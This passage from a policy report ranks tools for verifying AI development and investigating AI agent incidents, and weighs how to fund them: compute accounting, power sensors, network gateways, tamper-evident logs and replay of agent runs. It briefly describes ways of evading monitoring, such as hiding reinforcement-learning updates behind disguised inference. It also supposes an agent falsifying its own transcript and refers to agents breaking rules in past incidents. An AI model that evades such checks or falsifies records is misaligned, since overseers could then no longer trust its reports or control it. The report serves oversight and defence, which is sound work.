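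*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses how to verify where chips are, that no large training runs are under way and that model evaluations are authentic. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of the simpler restrictions they consider is a limit on the network capacity between groups of chips. Large training runs exchange huge amounts of data between chips, whereas a small group of chips can run a model for customers on its own. A limit between these two levels would make large-scale training impractical without anyone having to read the data, although it would be less effective against training methods that need less communication.

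### Prototypes and the order of work

The hardware is still at an early stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August 2026, described a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo Design, one of the companies in this field, hosts sensor-equipped GPUs for researchers, including the one that Gargiulo and Kulp used. Outsiders can use these prototypes to test detectors and disguises on real chips, but a test on one GPU doesn't show how a building with 100,000 of them would behave.

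David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that without finished verification tools, a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Finished tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work. Governments are more likely to accept a pause if hospitals and businesses can keep using the models they already have, which is a good reason to build the tools before any treaty exists.

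Engineers disagree about which permitted work to verify first. An inference-only agreement would let monitored chips run approved models but not train new ones. It is easier to check because an inspector can treat any sign of training as a violation. An agreement that allowed limited training would let some development continue, but inspectors would have to check that a run stays within the limits, which is technically harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that the inference-only approach is useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it.

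The boundary between training and inference is blurred. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts at a task, which is inference. A cheat could generate these attempts openly in a monitored data centre, disguised as work for customers, and update the weights on a smaller number of hidden chips. To catch this, inspectors would need to check what the inference was for as well as which model did it.

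### If better algorithms matter more than more chips

Training compute might be the wrong thing to verify. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports only on models trained with more operations than that. A similar threshold today would miss several of the world's most capable models.

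Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A threshold lowered at the same rate would soon cover many harmless projects.

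This objection is strong against agreements that only count operations, but weaker against the technologies themselves, because most of them can verify things other than the number of operations. A power sensor can detect training on the chips it monitors, however efficient the algorithm is. A commitment to a model's weights, together with recomputation or a zero-knowledge proof, can show that a company is serving the model that evaluators tested. An agreement could therefore require every model to pass certain tests before release, however little compute its training used. It could also ban training on monitored chips altogether, or allow only runs whose data and methods inspectors had approved.

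Hardware can't show whether the tests were any good or stop researchers from thinking of better algorithms. But researchers usually need chips to try out their ideas, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Monitoring chips would therefore remain useful even if the number of operations became a poor guide to danger.

Algorithmic progress weakens the search for undeclared chips more than it weakens other verification methods. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and the requirement falls sixfold each year, it would take about 1,700 chips next year and fewer than 300 the year after. A satellite can spot a building that uses as much electricity as a town, but 300 chips would fit in an ordinary office building. Rivals would therefore need an agreement to track chips from the factory onwards, and tracking would have to start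 while training a dangerous model still takes too many chips to hide.

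## Deciding which technologies to fund

A funder can pay for a tool that works but goes unused because nobody has the authority or a reason to use it. Before assessing the engineering, the funder should write down who would use the tool, what that person would decide with it, and which rule or contract would let her act on the result. For tamper-evident logs, the user is the leader of a response team, who has to decide whether a developer's records are complete, and the access agreement lets her see them. For a location check, the user is an export official deciding whether to renew a licence. A sensor that detects secret training has no such user yet, because no treaty bans the training. The funder might still pay for the sensor, but would be relying on countries to agree to a ban as well as on the sensor to work.

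If an application names only "policymakers" as the user, the funder should ask for a particular person, call that person, and find out what result would change their decision.

### Scoring the candidates

The funder can then score the remaining tools on six criteria. One is readiness, which the funder can rate using the scale in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The paper rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most were the least mature.

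The table uses a similar four-point scale for all six criteria, where 4 is best. The scores are rough judgements, except for readiness, which partly follows Ansari.

| Tool | Readiness | Speed of deployment | Low cost | Independence from chipmakers and developers | Resistance to cheating | Safety if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Secure rooms for investigators | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
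| Replay of agent runs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent identifiers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Network gateway | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Power sensors | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| On-chip metering | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The funder should set a minimum score for each criterion according to the tool's intended use, and drop any tool that falls below one. Adding up the rows instead would be a mistake, because agent identifiers, network gateways and power sensors would tie at 16 although they have little in common. Identifiers score 1 for resistance to cheating, which would rule them out for a treaty but hardly matters to a police force tracing a false tip.

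Resistance to cheating also depends on who might cheat. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. A determined government can break a seal on a container, but the inspectors will see that someone has broken it.

The last column covers three kinds of harm. Location checks and identifiers can help a government or company track people. A central store of agents' transcripts would be worth stealing, since it may contain passwords and working attacks. A chip that stops without a valid licence gives whoever issues the licences the power to shut down a competitor or a critic. The funder should see a design that limits these harms before paying for a prototype, because a chipmaker can't easily change the hardware after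 it ships.

Cost estimates should cover running a technology as well as building it. A tool that takes $2 million to build and $5 million a year to run will cost $27 million over five years.

### Why the market underfunds them

Suppose better logging software costs $12 million to develop. It would save each of five developers $3 million in investigation costs, and save outside victims $30 million. The total benefit would be $45 million, but no developer would pay $12 million to save $3 million. Each would rather wait for another to build it.

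*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about AI safety research in general, which has high initial costs and produces knowledge that others can use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Developers have a reason not to install agent identifiers, because making harms easier to trace also makes it easier for victims to sue the developer.

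Demand also stalls because regulators and data centre owners wait for each other. Regulators are reluctant to require a network gateway that nobody has tested in a working data centre. Nobody can run that test until an owner installs one, and owners have little reason to do so unless a regulator requires it.

Meanwhile, companies keep deploying agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models their incentive to do so. Computing lowers the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce experts raise the cost of checking the result. In the model, companies then deploy the work unchecked and let hidden risks build up.

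Some kinds of checking do attract investors. &Truth, a company founded in early 2026 that uses AI to help prove software correct, raised $70 million in its first round, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. That is more than five times the $13 million reported for Lucid Computing, which sells proof of where and how an AI model ran. One likely reason is that a bank will pay for safer software even if no regulator asks for it. But the comparison is weak evidence, because Sequent, a London company that also uses AI to search for proofs about code, raised only $2.2 million (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

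### Who pays now

Announced sums make the field look much richer than it is. In October 2026 Nvidia committed $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but it will provide this as computing time, worth $50 million a year, through its British cloud partners. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet chosen the providers or agreed commercial terms. Nvidia had committed four times as much to American science five days before the British announcement.

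At $2 an hour, $50 million would rent about 2,850 GPUs around the clock for a year. That is plenty for testing agents or repeating an incident hundreds of times. But a researcher who rents a GPU over the internet can't clamp a sensor around its power cable or try to break into its casing. Since the terms are still open, British researchers should ask for some machines they can take apart.

OpenAI's $1 billion programme, announced in September, also consists mostly of in-kind support. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists subsidised access to models, training, technical support and partnerships for recipients including water systems, electricity providers, local governments and regional banks. This support probably costs OpenAI less than its stated value, and a water company can't use it to pay an engineer.

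Lucid's $13 million is investors' money, although Lucid may not have received all of it. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a post on an investment blog, says the round closed on 4 November, but values the company on the assumption that the round "closes in full". The only purchase it itemises is $249,992 of shares, about 2 per cent of the total, bought by a subsidiary of a French property-media group. Lucid also plans to spend some of the money on business development and existing client work.

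| Source | Announced sum | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for British agent safety | $250 million over five years | Computing time | Pledge, with no contracts as of mid-October |
| OpenAI, for cyber defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Launched; the sum is not a record of spending |
| Lucid's investors | $13 million | Cash for shares | Reported as closed |
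| ARIA, a British research agency, for Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Research funding | Programme budget |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), for technical AI safety | About $40 million | Grants | Planned spending in a 2025 call for proposals |
| US National Science Foundation and partners, for safe learning systems | $20 million | Grants | Offered in 2023, partly with philanthropic money |
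| British government, for AI verification | None | — | Stated interest |

The Nvidia, OpenAI and Lucid announcements total $1.263 billion. Only Lucid's $13 million, about 1 per cent, is cash for a company whose main product is verification. The ARIA, Open Philanthropy and National Science Foundation programmes cover much broader research, so their budgets aren't a measure of funding for incident tools either.

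Muncaster reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country could in future draw on its history in chip design to develop AI verification, but he did not give a funding figure.

### Grants, prizes and guaranteed customers

| Instrument | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The research might fail | The funder pays even if nobody uses the result |
| Prize | Anyone can tell whether an entry has succeeded | Small teams have to find their own money first |
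| Advance purchase commitment | Engineers could finish the tool but see no customers | A badly written specification commits the buyer to a poor product |
| Procurement | The product exists | It reaches only the buyer's own suppliers |
| Mandate | The tool works and companies still won't install it | It can lock in a weak design |
| Public test site | Nobody trusts the inventors' own results | It produces only papers if no buyer acts on them |

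An advance purchase commitment is the least familiar of these. In 2009, donors pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines that met agreed standards, so manufacturers knew they would have customers in poor countries. A government could similarly promise to buy 500 network gateways at $40,000 each if the design survives 90 days of attacks by an independent team. It would spend $20 million if a design passed and pay only for the testing if none did.

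A purchase commitment would break the circle between demand and regulation, but it wouldn't help a university group that can't afford a first prototype. The funder should therefore start with a small grant, test the prototype at a public site, and offer the purchase commitment once engineers know what is achievable. A mandate should come last. Prizes suit narrow problems where the judges know the right answer, such as disguising a training run from a power sensor.

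Governments can use procurement to create demand for tools that already work. A department buying an AI agent could require the supplier to keep tamper-evident logs, usually without new legislation. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as other sources of demand. It cites a projection that the market for reducing AI risk will reach $276 billion by 2030. Much of that spending would presumably protect the customers themselves, so the projection doesn't show that anyone will pay for tools that protect outsiders.

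Compulsory insurance could also pay for research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that requiring developers to join an insurer they jointly owned would, in effect, enter them into a shared research venture. Each would then pay part of the $12 million for logging software. The paper still considers public grants essential.

### A ranked portfolio

The portfolio below assumes a funder with $30 million to spend over three years. It puts 60 per cent into tools for the next incident, 30 per cent into tools that need two or three years, and 10 per cent into speculative work.

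| Group | Rank | Tool | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next incident | 1 | Log integrity | $5 million |
| | 2 | Secure rooms for investigators | $5 million |
| | 3 | Replay of agent runs | $6 million |
| | 4 | Agent identification | $2 million |
| Two or three years | 5 | Network gateway | $2 million |
| | 6 | Power sensors | $4 million |
| | 7 | Compute accounting | $3 million |
| Speculative | 8 | On-chip metering | $2 million |
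| | 9 | Proof of training | $1 million |

Funders should start with log integrity because the other incident tools depend on it. If an agent has falsified its transcript, investigators who replay the run will be studying events that never happened. The money should go to free software that any developer can install and to people who try to defeat that software. Developers can pay for storage themselves, so funders don't need to cover it.

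A secure room contains isolated machines on which investigators can read transcripts and run a dangerous model. The largest developers can afford to provide one, so the funder should build a shared room for evidence from smaller companies and victims. The funder should place it at the organisation that houses the response team and publish the design.

Replay means restarting an agent from a saved point with the same model, instructions and tool responses. Investigators can then change one detail and see whether the agent still breaks the rules. METR could not do this with OpenAI's internal model after the Hugging Face attack. Replay gets the most money because it needs substitutes for every website and program the agent used. It ranks below the secure room because investigators need somewhere safe to run it. Identifiers rank fourth because OpenAI and others have already begun using them,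 so extra money would change less. The $2 million for identifiers would help small websites check and store signatures.

Funding for the network gateway should go to a demonstration before manufacturing, because its designers, Cankaya and colleagues, have published only a schematic. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, while taps on servers or network switches are easier to install but capture less data. Encryption between chips could also hide the data from a tap. A demonstration should therefore start at the edge of a small group of servers rather than at individual chips. Funding for power sensors would pay for trials in working data centres, because most results so far come from single chips and simulations.

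Compute accounting can show that a data centre has too little unaccounted-for chip time for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a system in which the operator records what its chips did and inspectors check the record, partly by rerunning some of the work. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a run that needs a million. But an operator could spread the run over five months, so inspectors have to keep a running total. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, so compute accounting is cheaper to start than most hardware approaches.

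With on-chip metering, a chip would count its own operations. Ansari describes one proposal that puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5 per cent, so they would need little space. The obstacle is the time required. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work began now, inspectors could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

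Ansari classes metering as needing research, a level above speculative. This report puts it in the speculative group because so much could change before anyone uses it, including how much computing a dangerous model needs. But Ansari also gives a good reason to fund it now. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips today, so it is feasible to add a meter to most of them, and that concentration may not last. The $2 million would pay for a prototype and attempts to break it. Proof of training, a cryptographic demonstration that a developer trained a model as it described, gets $1 million for basic research.

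Two tools from the previous section get nothing. Chipmakers already sell attestation, and Anthropic and its partners are developing zero-knowledge proofs.

### Logs against a gateway, in numbers

Comparing a tool for the next incident with a tool for a future treaty requires guesses, and it is better to state them openly. The figures below are invented, except for the six serious incidents a year, which matches the number of call-outs in the response team's budget.

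| | Log integrity | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 million | $10 million for a finished device |
| Chance that it works | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that someone needs it within five years | 100% | 5%, the chance of a suitable treaty |
| Benefit if it works and someone needs it | 30 incidents × $1 million saved = $30 million | $2 billion |
| Expected benefit | 0.9 × $30 million = **$27 million** | 0.4 × 0.05 × $2 billion = **$40 million** |
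| Benefit per dollar | **$5.40** | **$4.00** |

Logs rank first, but if the chance of a treaty is 7 per cent instead of 5, the gateway's benefit rises to $5.60 per dollar and it overtakes them. Nobody can forecast a treaty that precisely. The ranking is almost as sensitive to the table's assumption that the funder is responsible for everything the logs achieve. If there is a 30 per cent chance that developers would have installed equally good logs anyway, the benefit of funding them falls to $3.78 per dollar, and the gateway again ranks first.

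Paying in stages changes the result more than arguing about either number would. Suppose a $2 million demonstration would reliably show whether the gateway works. The funder would pay the other $8 million only in the 40 per cent of cases where it works, so the expected cost falls from $10 million to $5.2 million, and the benefit per dollar rises to about $7.70. A real demonstration would be less conclusive, but it is still worth funding now. The funder can hold the $8 million until the result is in and there is some sign of a treaty.

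### Disagreements about priorities

The portfolio differs from the most systematic attempt to rank the field, *AI Security Priorities*, by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations. Fourteen workshop participants scored possible projects for importance, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. The two projects rated most important were a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI systems, and sharing information about threats and incidents. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth, and mathematical proof of security properties ninth.

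None of those three technologies appears in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where an online hub of security resources ranked first and incident response playbooks ranked third. That supports funding preparation before exotic hardware. However, "cost" in this ranking includes difficulty and coordination as well as money, so the ranking doesn't measure what a funder would get per dollar. Neither list includes a tool for checking compliance with an arms-control style agreement between states, since the project was about security.

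Some of the authors also have a financial interest. Irregular sells adversarial testing of AI systems, and its staff helped design the research method. Specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The ranking is still useful, but a funder should be more cautious about the testing specifications than about the playbooks.

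OpenAI argues for spending on cyber defence. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use AI to fix flaws before attackers find them. In a separate appeal, OpenAI asked governments and companies to provide tools, funding and practical help, especially for critical infrastructure. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls with similar urgency for organisations to strengthen their defences, within months if possible.

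Much of the case for patching is right. Fixing the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal would have kept out OpenAI's agent, a criminal or an open-weight model, without anyone needing to know which to expect. Patching can also be quick. Narayan said a British government monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. A hospital or water company with a small budget should put patching ahead of anything in the portfolio.

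But patching a vulnerability doesn't reveal what an agent did before the patch, or whether the developer has repaired the model. OpenAI also has an interest in defenders using its products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the company launched the programme on the same day as a model it had classed as a "Critical" cyber risk. Public money for cyber defence should let a water company choose a rival's model or hire an engineer instead.

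A more basic objection is that legal power and staff are scarcer than tools. Egan, Michaels and Withers raised concerns about the lack of both in 2025, and the Hugging Face investigation supports them. Better logs and a secure room would have helped, but no tool would have let the investigators set their own scope or stay longer than six days.

A country without a response team should therefore pay for the team first. The portfolio's $10 million a year would more than cover the team costed earlier. A charity can't give that team legal powers, but it can pay lawyers to draft access agreements and ask developers to sign them. Funding for log integrity shouldn't wait for those negotiations, because investigators who gain access to a developer's records next year will find only what the developer has saved by then.
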